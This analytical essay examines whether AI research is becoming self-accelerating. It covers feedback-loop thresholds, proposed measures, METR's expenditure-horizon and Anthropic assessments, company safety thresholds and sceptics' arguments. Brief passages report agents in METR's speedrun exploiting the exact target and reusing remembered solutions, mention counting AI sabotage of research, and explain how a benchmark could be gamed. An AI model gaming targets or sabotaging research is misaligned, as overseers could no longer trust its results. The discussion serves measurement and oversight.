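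Forethought estimates about a 60 percent chance of more than three years of AI progress within one year, and about a 20 percent chance of more than ten. A year of progress here means the total progress made in a year at recent rates. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of that progress to software and hold compute fixed, so three years of total progress requires six years of software progress.

Reaching three years of total progress in one year doesn't require self-sustaining acceleration. If software progress became eight times as fast and stayed at that pace, a year would bring eight years of software progress, or four years of total progress. Reaching ten years usually also requires r to stay above 1 for a long time.

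In the median case, the loop doesn't keep accelerating. The simulations lower r by the same amount each time software doubles, until it reaches zero at the limits of software. Progress accelerates only while r is above 1. If r starts at 1.2, it falls below 1 after a sixth of the doublings available before the limits. By then software is between 10 and 460 times better, depending on how far away the limits are. Progress slows after that, though it would have to slow a great deal to return to its old pace.

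Davidson and Houlden assume that r declines evenly, and they describe the distance to the limits as a massive uncertainty. They also set σ to 1, the middle case in Whitfill and Wu's analysis. If experiments are harder to replace than this value implies, the loop will slow sooner. Their estimate of a 60 percent chance that progress accelerates at first is close to Tadepalli's 49 percent, but the two estimates aren't independent because they draw on some of the same research about algorithmic progress.

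### The slower loop through revenue and chips

All these conditions hold compute fixed, but better models also bring in revenue, which pays for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues show that the strengths of this economic loop and the research loop add together. With the research loop at 0.56, the economic loop would have to contribute another 0.44 for the total to reach 1. That would require a company's budget to grow by about 7 percent for each ECI point, if compute grows in proportion to the budget and the money goes only into larger training runs.

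That requirement may not be hard to meet, since the revenue of leading AI companies has grown about threefold a year. But most of their budgets still come from investors, and nobody has yet estimated how much capability alone adds to those budgets. New chips also need factories, data centres and electricity, so this loop takes years, while a software improvement might take weeks. In the United States, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

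## Signs that would show compounding returns

Fast progress in AI has at least five possible explanations, and several may be true at once. Companies may be spending more on compute and staff, letting models use more inference compute on each task, or tuning models to the benchmarks. AI tools may have given research a one-off speed-up, after which the pace stays constant. Or the research loop may have become self-sustaining. Company reports seldom separate these causes. The technology site Tom's Hardware points out that Anthropic's essay gives no breakdown of how much recent gain came from a self-improvement loop and how much from compute, data and human-led research.

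A sign is informative only if some explanations predict it and others don't. The table considers each explanation separately. Its last two rows assume that researchers measure progress on unseen tasks with a fixed budget per task.

| Sign | More compute or staff | More inference per task | Benchmark tuning | One-off speed-up | Self-sustaining loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores rise faster | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
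| Scores rise faster with a fixed budget per task | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scores rise faster on tasks developers haven't seen | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI does a growing share of research work | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Progress is faster than before with outside inputs fixed | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Progress keeps getting faster with outside inputs fixed | No | No | No | No | Yes |

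Only the last sign is specific to a self-sustaining loop. It is also the hardest to observe, because no leading company holds its inputs fixed.

### Why one doubling isn't enough

Suppose two companies measure their progress as the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles in each half-year.

| Half-year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off speed-up | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
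| Compounding | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4.5 |

The two series are identical for the first three periods, so an observer who has just seen the pace double can't tell which company is which. The fourth period may not be enough either, because if each figure has a typical error of 0.5, a reading of 2.5 fits both series equally well. By the fifth period the gap is five times the error, but the compounding company's efficiency has already grown about 180-fold since the end of the third. Compounding can also stop, as in a series of 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, which would match the second company's until the last figure.

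Even the second series counts as compounding only if progress grew faster than outside inputs. Suppose that company's staff and compute also grew in the proportions 1, 1, 2, 3, 4.5, and that doubling them doubles progress. Progress per unit of input then stayed constant, and with fixed inputs the series would have been 1, 1, 1, 1, 1. At most, AI offset the growing difficulty of research. If inputs had grown only in the proportions 1, 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5, progress per unit would have been 1, 1, 1.3, 1.5, 1.8, which is much better evidence of a loop.

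AI labour makes this accounting harder. Buying more chips to run AI researchers adds an outside input, but getting more research from the same chips because the models are better or need less compute is part of the loop.

### Feedback strength, propagation, difficulty and cycle time

Burtsev proposes estimating the parts of the loop separately over successive development cycles. They combine into a reproduction number:

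reproduction number = feedback strength × share that propagates / growth in difficulty.

Feedback strength is how much an extra unit of capability would raise research productivity if none of the gain were lost. Operational closure is the share of that gain that reaches the next system. Growth in difficulty is how much the same unit of capability lowers the productivity of further research. Gains grow from one cycle to the next if the number combining these three quantities is above 1, and fade if it is below 1. This condition is closely related to r × u × c > 1.

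Suppose an extra unit of capability would raise research productivity by 30 percent, half of that gain propagates, and further progress becomes 10 percent harder. The reproduction number is then 0.3 × 0.5 / 0.1 = 1.5. If only a quarter of the gain propagated, it would be 0.75. A company could therefore cross the threshold of 1 by getting better at testing and adopting AI-generated ideas, even if its models stayed the same.

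Cycle time, the delay before an improvement in AI raises research productivity, doesn't affect the threshold in this model, but it limits how fast a loop can grow. The growth rate of a small extra gain can't exceed the natural logarithm of the reproduction number divided by the cycle time, however quickly research proceeds. With Burtsev's assumed cycle of half a year and a reproduction number of 1.5, the gain takes at least 10 months to double. With a reproduction number of 1.1, it takes at least 3.6 years, slow enough to be mistaken for ordinary progress.

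Feedback can also speed up progress a lot below the threshold. In one simulation where the number never reaches 1, the model reaches superintelligence, an arbitrary point high on its capability scale, in year 74 with feedback and year 96 without it. Burtsev chose the settings to illustrate the model, because nobody has directly measured feedback strength, propagation or difficulty.

Measuring one company may not be enough, because ideas spread between companies. Suppose two companies each have an internal reproduction number of 0.7, and each improvement at one also leads to an average of 0.4 improvements at the other. Neither company could sustain acceleration alone, but together they could, because their combined reproduction number is 1.1.

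### What companies could measure

Cunningham and colleagues list data that companies could share to help outsiders estimate the condition in their paper. The largest gaps are in data on how fast algorithmic efficiency grows inside companies, how companies divide research spending between people, experiments and AI labour, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Publishing the training compute of models released since 2024 would help fill the first gap. Total research spending would help too, but only with an index of input prices, because compute gets cheaper while wages don't. If chip prices halve, a company that spends the same amount on chips gets twice as many.

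They also want randomised trials that measure how much extra capability adds to productivity. METR's pilot, in which participants were 1.8 times as fast with Claude Fable 5 as with Opus 4.6, is a small step towards this. If all research sped up by that much, the gain would exceed the threshold of 15 percent per ECI point, provided the two models were less than about four points apart. But the pilot tested only one optimisation task, so it can't show that the speed-up applies to all research.

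*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) proposes 14 measures. Four concern only human oversight, such as counts of incidents in which an AI system sabotages research. Most of the others track how much of the work AI does. The most direct measure of progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed for a given level of performance, but it doesn't show what caused the fall.

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) adds another measure, the gap between the models a company uses internally and those it has released. The report describes a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. The table compares some of these measures. A "leading" measure can change before automation affects research, and a "lagging" measure changes afterwards.

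| Measure | Timing | Easy to game? | Other ways it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks of AI research tasks | Leading | Yes | Real research has vaguer goals and takes longer |
| Trials of people, AI and mixed teams on the same task | Leading | Partly | The choice of task can favour one group |
| Staff estimates of uplift | Roughly current | Yes | People misjudge their own speed |
| Researchers' time spent directing or checking AI | Lagging | Partly | Changes in company priorities also shift time |
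| Share of compute that runs AI for internal work | Lagging | Harder | Cheaper models and customer demand change the share |
| Compute as a share of research spending | Lagging | Harder | Larger training runs and chip prices change it too |
| Number of researchers | Lagging | Harder | It may rise until automation is nearly complete |
| Compute needed for a given performance | Lagging | Partly | Some savings come from larger training runs |
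| Gap between internal and released models | Lagging | Partly | Companies delay releases for other reasons |

The number of researchers may rise because automating part of a job can make the rest of it more valuable. If AI writes the code but people still have to choose research directions, a company may want more people who are good at choosing them.

*How to game the METR plot* notes that only 14 tasks in METR's time-horizon data took people between one and four hours, the range that mattered for the leading models of 2025. The topics of these tasks were public, so a developer who collected training data on the same topics could improve the score without intending to game it. Each extra task solved would raise the success rate in that range by 7 percentage points.

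Accounting figures are harder to manipulate if someone audits them, but companies have reasons to keep them secret. Chan and colleagues rate the breakdown of compute use as highly sensitive, because it would show competitors a company's resources and research productivity. They also warn that a company might understate automation for fear of government intervention. They suggest confidential reports to governments and checks by independent organisations.

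A more basic problem is that the share of work automated can be a poor guide to how much automation speeds up research. Suppose AI's part of the work takes no time and people do the rest at their old speed. Research is then 10 times as fast with 90 percent of the work automated, 20 times as fast with 95 percent, and 100 times as fast with 99 percent. Going from 95 to 99 percent makes research five times as fast, while automating the first 50 percent only doubles its speed. Chan and colleagues warn that removing a final human bottleneck could greatly speed up progress while barely changing the measures.

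### METR's expenditure horizon

An agent may make more progress than people on a research task when the budget is small, but less when it is large. METR (2026) defines the agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and people make equal progress. The budget covers both experiments and running the model, so an agent can't look better just by using more compute.

METR tried the measure on the nanoGPT speedrun and estimated that each 1 percent of speed-up cost about $2,500 in human labour, based on roughly 16 hours of work at $150 an hour. The estimate comes partly from interviews with two leading contributors, who had spent about 142 hours on six records that together cut training time by 9.8 percent. METR also had a language model estimate the effort behind every record since January 2025.

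This cost stayed about the same while training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5, so research didn't get noticeably harder over that range. METR doubts this would hold over a wider range. The estimate also leaves out much of the thinking behind the records; one contributor reported about 500 hours of background thought and discussion over a year.

Six models then tried to speed up the code that had set a record of about 86 seconds in March 2026. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days. When a solution seemed faster, METR ran it at least 40 more times, and the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 did best, with a real speed-up of about 1.5 percent, followed by GPT-5.5 with about 1 percent. METR values all human work on the contest at about $250,000 and concludes that agents working alone had contributed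 little to its progress.

The horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human progress.

| Human cost of a 1 percent gain | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

At the lowest cost, even the order of the two models changes. The size of the speed-up is more stable than the horizon.

Speed-ups can also overstate the value of the work. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60 percent of Opus 4.8's gain and 50 percent of GPT-5.5's. Some of the remaining gain came from exploiting the exact target, for example by ceasing to train part of the network once the model was very close to it. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, mostly small changes to a few settings. But it also studied its own training logs and sped up the code that feeds data to the model, which the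 maintainer considered the best idea in the batch.

Choosing a fair starting point is difficult. In earlier runs that started from a November 2024 record, models used improvements they remembered from later records, and Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply known improvements. Starting from the March 2026 code avoided this, but agents had already contributed to it, so fewer easy gains remained. METR also couldn't find out whether OpenAI and Anthropic train their models on this contest.

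The results are already dated. The Decoder, a technology news site, notes that METR didn't test Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5. A longer horizon in newer models would be an early sign that agents are becoming better researchers, but it wouldn't show that their work improves the next generation. The measure also leaves out people and agents working together, which is how most AI-assisted research happens.

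The horizon exists only while agents' returns to spending fall faster than people's. *Expenditure on Agents* (Cunningham, 2026) argues that this has generally been true so far, because agents tend either to do a task more cheaply than people or to fail however much is spent. If agents outperformed people at every budget, the two curves would never cross, and METR would measure agents as it measures people, by the cost of each additional 1 percent improvement.

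### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Cunningham and colleagues suggest testing whether fixed compute would stop a loop by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute. Random assignment matters because companies normally give both to their most promising projects, which makes it hard to tell what either contributes. The experiment would be expensive. A cheaper version would vary the amount of AI labour, and an even cheaper option is to ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

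Doubling may be too small a change to be informative. The table shows how much research effort rises when only labour grows, assuming labour and compute each start at half of research spending. As before, σ measures how easily one can replace the other.

| Labour multiplied by | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |

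The cases hardly differ after a doubling of research labour, so even honest managers probably couldn't distinguish them. After a hundredfold increase, the difference is enormous. No company can hire a hundred times as many researchers for an experiment, but AI agents make a test on that scale possible for a single project. However, copies of one agent may run out of ideas before they run out of compute, which would make labour look less useful than it is. Using several models, and adding people to some teams, would help distinguish a shortage of ideas from a shortage of compute.

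Another telling experiment is to give successive models the same research problem, with the same starting code, tools and budget. If the budget is fixed and the problem is kept private, better results can't be explained by extra inference or by tuning to the problem. In a second note on measuring ability, METR (2026) says a raw score is enough if more spending hardly changes it, but comparisons must account for spending if it raises the score a lot.

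Suppose four models, each five ECI points above the last, speed up a program by 1, 2, 4 and 12 percent. The first two steps each double the gain, a growth rate of about 14 percent per ECI point. The last step triples it, a rate of about 22 percent per point. If results on many problems followed this pattern, and research effort as a whole rose as quickly, u would have crossed the 15 percent threshold. A single problem could show such a jump just because the last model happened to use the right trick.

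METR's speedrun test is the nearest existing example, but it can't establish such a trend with so few models and only one problem. Even a clear trend wouldn't explain why the later models are better, since their developer may simply have trained them with more compute. To test the whole loop, researchers could build one small model with help from an older AI system and another with help from a newer one, using the same people, compute and time. They would then compare how well the two small models do research, and repeat the process for several generations. This extends the improver test from single agents to a whole research team. The single-agent test checks, in the terms of *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), whether a retained change affects how the next improvement comes about.

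### Company thresholds

Leading AI companies have safety frameworks that call for extra precautions once a model reaches certain capabilities. Chan and colleagues describe how the versions in force in March 2026 treated AI research.

| Company | Threshold for automated AI research | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Compressing two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one | Pace of progress |
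| OpenAI ("High" level) | As useful as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Help to researchers |
| Google DeepMind | Able to speed up AI development significantly | Potential effect on pace |

OpenAI's threshold could be met well before Anthropic's. Even if the assistant OpenAI describes doubled every researcher's output, progress would be only about 1.5 times as fast under Greenblatt's formula, with compute fixed. Google DeepMind's wording, as Chan and colleagues summarise it, doesn't specify how much acceleration counts as significant. Its framework recommends strong security for models that reach the threshold.

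A one-off speed-up could cross all three thresholds. In the invented series, both companies double their pace in the third half-year, although only one is compounding. Such thresholds are reasonable for a safety framework, since a doubled pace leaves less time to test models even if it never rises again. But an announcement that a model has crossed one wouldn't be evidence of a self-sustaining loop.

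### How opposed views can fit the same data

Better data may not end the disagreement. Participants with strong views at the CSET workshop mostly fell into two camps, one expecting rapid progress to very advanced AI and the other expecting slower progress that levels off. Toner and colleagues found that each camp's assumptions let it explain away contrary evidence.

Models at the time struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expected slow progress could treat this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone who expected fast progress could blame the software connecting the model to the computer and predict a sudden improvement once engineers fixed it. Evidence of success is just as ambiguous. If AI automates more research tasks each year, one side expects this to speed up the automation of the rest, while the other thinks AI is finishing the tasks that are easy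 to specify and check, and that progress will soon stall.

The workshop report describes four ways automation could develop, and in all of them AI does a growing share of today's tasks. In one, the gains compound and remove each bottleneck in turn. In another, research yields too little to keep progress accelerating. In a third, a few tasks that AI can't do hold back the whole process. In the last, progress continues but keeps creating new kinds of work for people. A list of tasks drawn up in 2025 and never updated would miss that new work and could show almost complete automation while people remained essential. It would help to record which new tasks researchers take on as AI takes over the old ones.

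Both sides could also agree in advance on which results would change their minds, such as the gain per ECI point across several generations of models on the same set of problems. The decisive evidence might still come late. Toner and colleagues arrange research skills on a ladder, with engineering at the bottom, followed by running experiments, forming ideas and setting strategy. They knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs, and they warn that signs of progress there may appear only shortly before full automation.

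## Is AI progress accelerating, and is AI the cause?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) mainly concludes that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did over the previous year and a half, and that AI is probably the main reason the pace is still so high. Benchmark scores support the claim about speed, but the claim about its cause is mostly a judgement, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

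### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

From mid-August to late October 2026, METR had the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff working inside Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. The data covered unreleased models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR neither asked for nor received access to try those models itself.

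Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, and METR could disclose when Anthropic did so. The redactions cover METR's estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said this information could help other developers speed up. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations are very uncertain about what it means. The evidence may therefore not strengthen the published case, though some readers assume it does.

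METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models. One team member declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) nevertheless describes the report as commissioned by Anthropic, and notes that the company was about to go public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. Such a company benefits from appearing to make fast progress, which is a good reason to want the redacted evidence checked. However, Anthropic's own public estimate in August was lower than METR's.

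### The change in slope

METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It compared how fast scores rose from March 2024 to October 2025 with how fast they have risen since. The table separates METR's calculations from its judgments.

| Result | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of AECI after October 2025 compared with before | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Benchmark scores |
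| The same with other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times | Benchmark scores |
| The same with models from all developers included | 1.4 times | Benchmark scores |
| Pace of improvement on well-specified tasks | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise METR | Judgement of most of the team, partly from redacted evidence |
| Share of the current acceleration due to AI | Perhaps 80% | Judgement, partly from redacted evidence |

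The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is narrower than the real uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers the uncertainty in each model's score but not in the choice of models. The estimate also depends on an assumption about how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed. Changing that assumption gives results from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. Every version shows some acceleration, but at 1.1 it would be negligible.

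METR suggests that the figure of 1.4 may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR also warns that Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly before October 2025, which would make an ordinary pace afterwards look fast. Anthropic's newest models get nearly everything right on many of the benchmarks, which makes differences between them harder to measure.

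All of these figures concern tasks with clear instructions and gradable answers. METR doesn't know how far the improvement extends to open-ended work.

### One jump or a steeper trend

Before METR published, people had argued about whether Mythos Preview had started a faster trend or was a one-time jump above the old one. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, reads the recent trend on METR's chart as 29 AECI points a year, which puts the earlier trend at about 15. But a steady gain of 15 points a year plus a single 14-point jump would also add up to 29 points in the year of the jump. The two cases can be told apart only in later data, because after a one-time jump the gain would return to 15 points a year.

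Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could support a single jump, but argues that the unreleased ones rule it out because they stayed on the steeper trend. Including them raised the estimate to 1.9, from the 1.7 that Anthropic had published with an earlier model. dprkay also rejects a jump alone, but finds that a jump at Mythos fits METR's chart quite well if the trend afterwards is 1.63 times as steep as before. In that case, part of the 1.9 came from an event that won't recur every year, such as training a larger model.

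The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist raises a more serious challenge in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024). OpenAI's scores on the ordinary ECI began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's sped up by a similar factor, but not until late 2025. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's change. nostalgebraist therefore suggests that both companies got the same boost from large-scale reinforcement learning, and that Anthropic got it later.

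If coding agents now double the pace of research, OpenAI should have sped up a second time, because its researchers use agents heavily too, but nostalgebraist sees only one break in each company's trend. This is reasonable evidence against AI as the main cause, but it isn't decisive. The public data are sparse, and a second break at OpenAI could be too recent to see or limited to unreleased models. METR also thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but it claims that AI has since become the main reason for the faster pace. A straight line on a chart can't show whether the cause changed, so METR's claim depends heavily on the redacted evidence.

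Industry-wide trends can also mislead when companies grow at different rates. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had to grow faster than before to produce this acceleration. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total sped up as Anthropic became a larger part of it.

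### Why METR credits AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It had Anthropic's own records of the compute used for pretraining and reinforcement learning, while outsiders have to guess these amounts. An increase large enough to explain the change would also have been hard to miss. If an AECI point is worth about as much as an ECI point, which takes about a fifth of a doubling of compute, the extra 14 points a year would have required about three more doublings a year, making compute's annual growth factor about eight times what it was on the earlier trend. Kaplan's statement that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used fewer than 10^26 operations also makes a sudden surge unlikely.

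The 80 percent figure is AI's share of the acceleration, not of all progress. If Anthropic's pace doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, then without AI the company would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. People, compute and older methods would still account for 60 percent of the current pace.

One researcher told METR in an interview that colleagues had often skipped experiments that would have taken a day or more to code, and that with AI they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much AI contributed. They also told METR that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though they saw early signs that it might soon.

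Experimental compute could still explain the change, despite METR's confidence about training compute. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. Counting that compute separately reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

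Under Greenblatt's formula, if labour and compute grow by the same factor, labour gets 55 percent of the credit and compute 45 percent. Applying that split to METR's estimate would reduce AI labour's share of the acceleration from 80 percent to 44 percent. Tadepalli infers the growth in research compute from Anthropic's incentives, so the true split could be quite different.

AI may have helped cause even the part of the gain that came from extra compute, because Anthropic might not have bought or reassigned those chips if AI hadn't made its researchers more productive. But progress is self-sustaining only if it can keep speeding up with compute fixed, so testing for that requires subtracting the part that came from more chips, even if AI led the company to use them.

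### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

The size of the speed-up matters to Anthropic's safety policy as well as to forecasters. In its August 2026 public risk report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated a speed-up factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

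In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July 15 models were low, but thinks those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

METR had been more critical of the previous edition, Anthropic's February report. In May, METR (2026) found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR objected to the size and wording of a staff survey, and to an argument that didn't account for how much AI might speed up research before automating all of it. The August report at least contained a numerical estimate that METR could check against internal data.

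Under the version of Anthropic's policy in force since July, the threshold is met when AI progress is, or is about to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told prospective investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interprets METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has already met it. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

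The choice of baseline could change the answer. METR compared the recent pace with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate. If Anthropic's fastest earlier rate was 20 percent above that average, METR's ratio of 1.9 falls to 1.6, below the threshold.

### Google DeepMind's steady pace

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that it had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, October 2026) reports that Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and that about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

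The report is a counterexample to the idea that progress must speed up once AI writes most of a company's code. It doesn't contradict METR's analysis of Anthropic, because two companies can use AI differently and get different results. Anthropic may have automated more of the work that limits its progress. Google's index may also measure different abilities from AECI. No outside group has examined Google's data as METR examined Anthropic's.

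In an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026). He was referring to AI helping to build its successors.

The two statements are compatible. AI could contribute a lot to progress that isn't speeding up if research is getting harder and the company's progress would otherwise have slowed. Suppose harder problems would have cut the index's yearly gain from 10 points to 7, and AI added 3. AI would then account for 30% of the progress, but the index would still rise 10 points a year. The situation at Google may also have changed between the two statements. The interview doesn't include a measurement that would distinguish these explanations.

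### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

Some sceptics accept that AI helps with research but doubt that it helps enough to sustain an acceleration. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the technology writer and novelist Ramez Naam argues that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times as strong as it is now just to sustain itself. He says that real research is harder than benchmarks, that ideas are getting harder to find, and that companies need exponentially more resources to keep up their present pace. Better AI may be necessary just to prevent a slowdown. Naam still expects AI to improve extremely fast by the standards of other technologies.

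If a loop must become 5 to 10 times stronger to reach the threshold of 1, its current strength is 0.1 to 0.2. Cunningham and colleagues' calibration gives a similar value, 0.19, if AI makes researchers more productive but leaves experimental compute unchanged.

Naam wrote in September that the data showed no signs of runaway acceleration. Six weeks later, METR found that one leading company had roughly doubled its pace. This weakens Naam's argument, but a doubled pace doesn't require a self-sustaining loop. In a loop of strength s, an initial gain in efficiency leads to a further gain s times as large, then one s² times as large, and so on. When s is below 1, the total is 1/(1 − s) times the initial gain. If outside inputs kept growing as before, a loop of strength 0.5 would eventually double the pace of algorithmic progress and then hold it there.

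Naam's range for the loop's strength, 0.1 to 0.2, would raise the pace by 11 to 25 percent. METR's central estimate therefore suggests a stronger loop than Naam's, if AI is the main cause. But METR wouldn't be surprised by a pace as low as 1.3 times the old one, which corresponds to a strength of 0.23, just above Naam's range. Both estimates are too uncertain for either to rule out the other, and the formula describes a long-run pace that may not show up in one year of data.

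The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan questions whether delegating work to AI implies faster progress. Commenting on Anthropic's chart of how far it has automated various research tasks, he points out that AI already writes nearly all the code for many software teams. These teams ship somewhat faster, but the benefit to users is still unclear, and the teams still need people. He expects people to keep the work that is too hard to specify as a task, so they will remain a bottleneck even when AI does everything else.

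Narayanan also warns of a "production-progress paradox": individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. AI could make this worse if everyone uses similar models and ends up with similar ideas. This objection applies only partly to METR's measurement, because AECI tracks how good the finished models are, not how much code or how many experiments went into them. It still applies in part because AECI consists of tasks that someone has already specified.

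### Cotra's tenfold estimate

Cotra argues in three steps that if AI has doubled the pace of AI progress, it must have sped up researchers far more than twofold.

1. Capability depends on algorithms and training compute, and AI speeds up only the algorithms. If each normally supplies half of the growth, doubling the total means tripling the pace of algorithmic progress. If algorithms supply two thirds, it means 2.5 times the pace. Allowing for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
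2. Algorithmic progress depends on researchers' labour and on experimental compute. If the two matter equally and compute doesn't grow any faster than before, labour must speed up by the square of that figure, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. After several months at that pace, Cotra puts it at about 10.

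A tenfold speed-up means that each researcher gets ten days' work done in a day. Linch stresses that this is worth much more than having ten times as many researchers, because research is hard to divide among more people (*AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, 2026). Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same effect by hiring, however many people it hired.

Cotra's figure is close to what Anthropic's staff report. In informal Slack polls in October, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. But they voted with emoji reactions, and METR treats the result as very loose evidence. In July, Kwa published an estimate, based on the volume of code, that coding agents gave a speed-up of only about 2.5 times. If both Kwa and Cotra are right, the speed-up quadrupled within a few months.

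Cotra's result depends heavily on its assumptions. Kaplan says that algorithmic progress accounts for most recent gains in capability. If it supplies 80 percent of them, algorithms need to improve only 2.25 times as fast to double the total rate, and squaring that gives an estimate of about 5. Tadepalli's point about research compute also lowers the estimate. Under Greenblatt's formula, making algorithmic progress 2.5 times as fast requires a 5.3-fold speed-up of labour if experimental compute has followed its old trend, but only a threefold one if the company has twice the compute that trend predicts.

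The third step implies that, if the return to research stays the same, several years of faster algorithmic progress would show that the contribution of AI or compute was still growing, even if the pace never rose again. According to Cunningham and colleagues, research effort had to triple each year to sustain the old pace, so a pace twice as fast would require effort to grow ninefold each year. Human staff can't grow that quickly. One year is too short to tell, because a sudden rise in effort can produce fast progress for a while before research gets noticeably harder.

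### Does a tenfold speed-up meet the threshold?

In the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, the loop sustains itself if each ECI point raises research effort by about 15 percent in natural logarithms, or about 16.6 percent in ordinary compound growth. At that rate, effort grows tenfold over about 15 points, so a tenfold speed-up meets the threshold only if models improved by about 15 points or fewer while it happened. This is only a rough check that combines figures from Cunningham and colleagues and from Cotra, neither of whom makes the comparison.

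But making labour ten times as fast doesn't make total effort ten times as large, because experimental compute hasn't grown with it. The table shows how much this matters.

| Weight of labour in research effort | Rise in effort from tenfold labour | Meets the threshold if gained over |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10-fold | 15 ECI points or fewer |
| 55% (Greenblatt) | 3.5-fold | 8 points or fewer |
| 50% (Cotra) | 3.2-fold | 7 points or fewer |
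| One third | 2.2-fold | 5 points or fewer |

The actual gap is larger than any of these. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 ECI points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting point in the calibration, and the internal models of October 2026 are better than Opus 4.8. Even if labour were the only input, a tenfold speed-up over 16 points would mean a loop strength of 0.94. With Cotra's equal weights, it would be 0.47.

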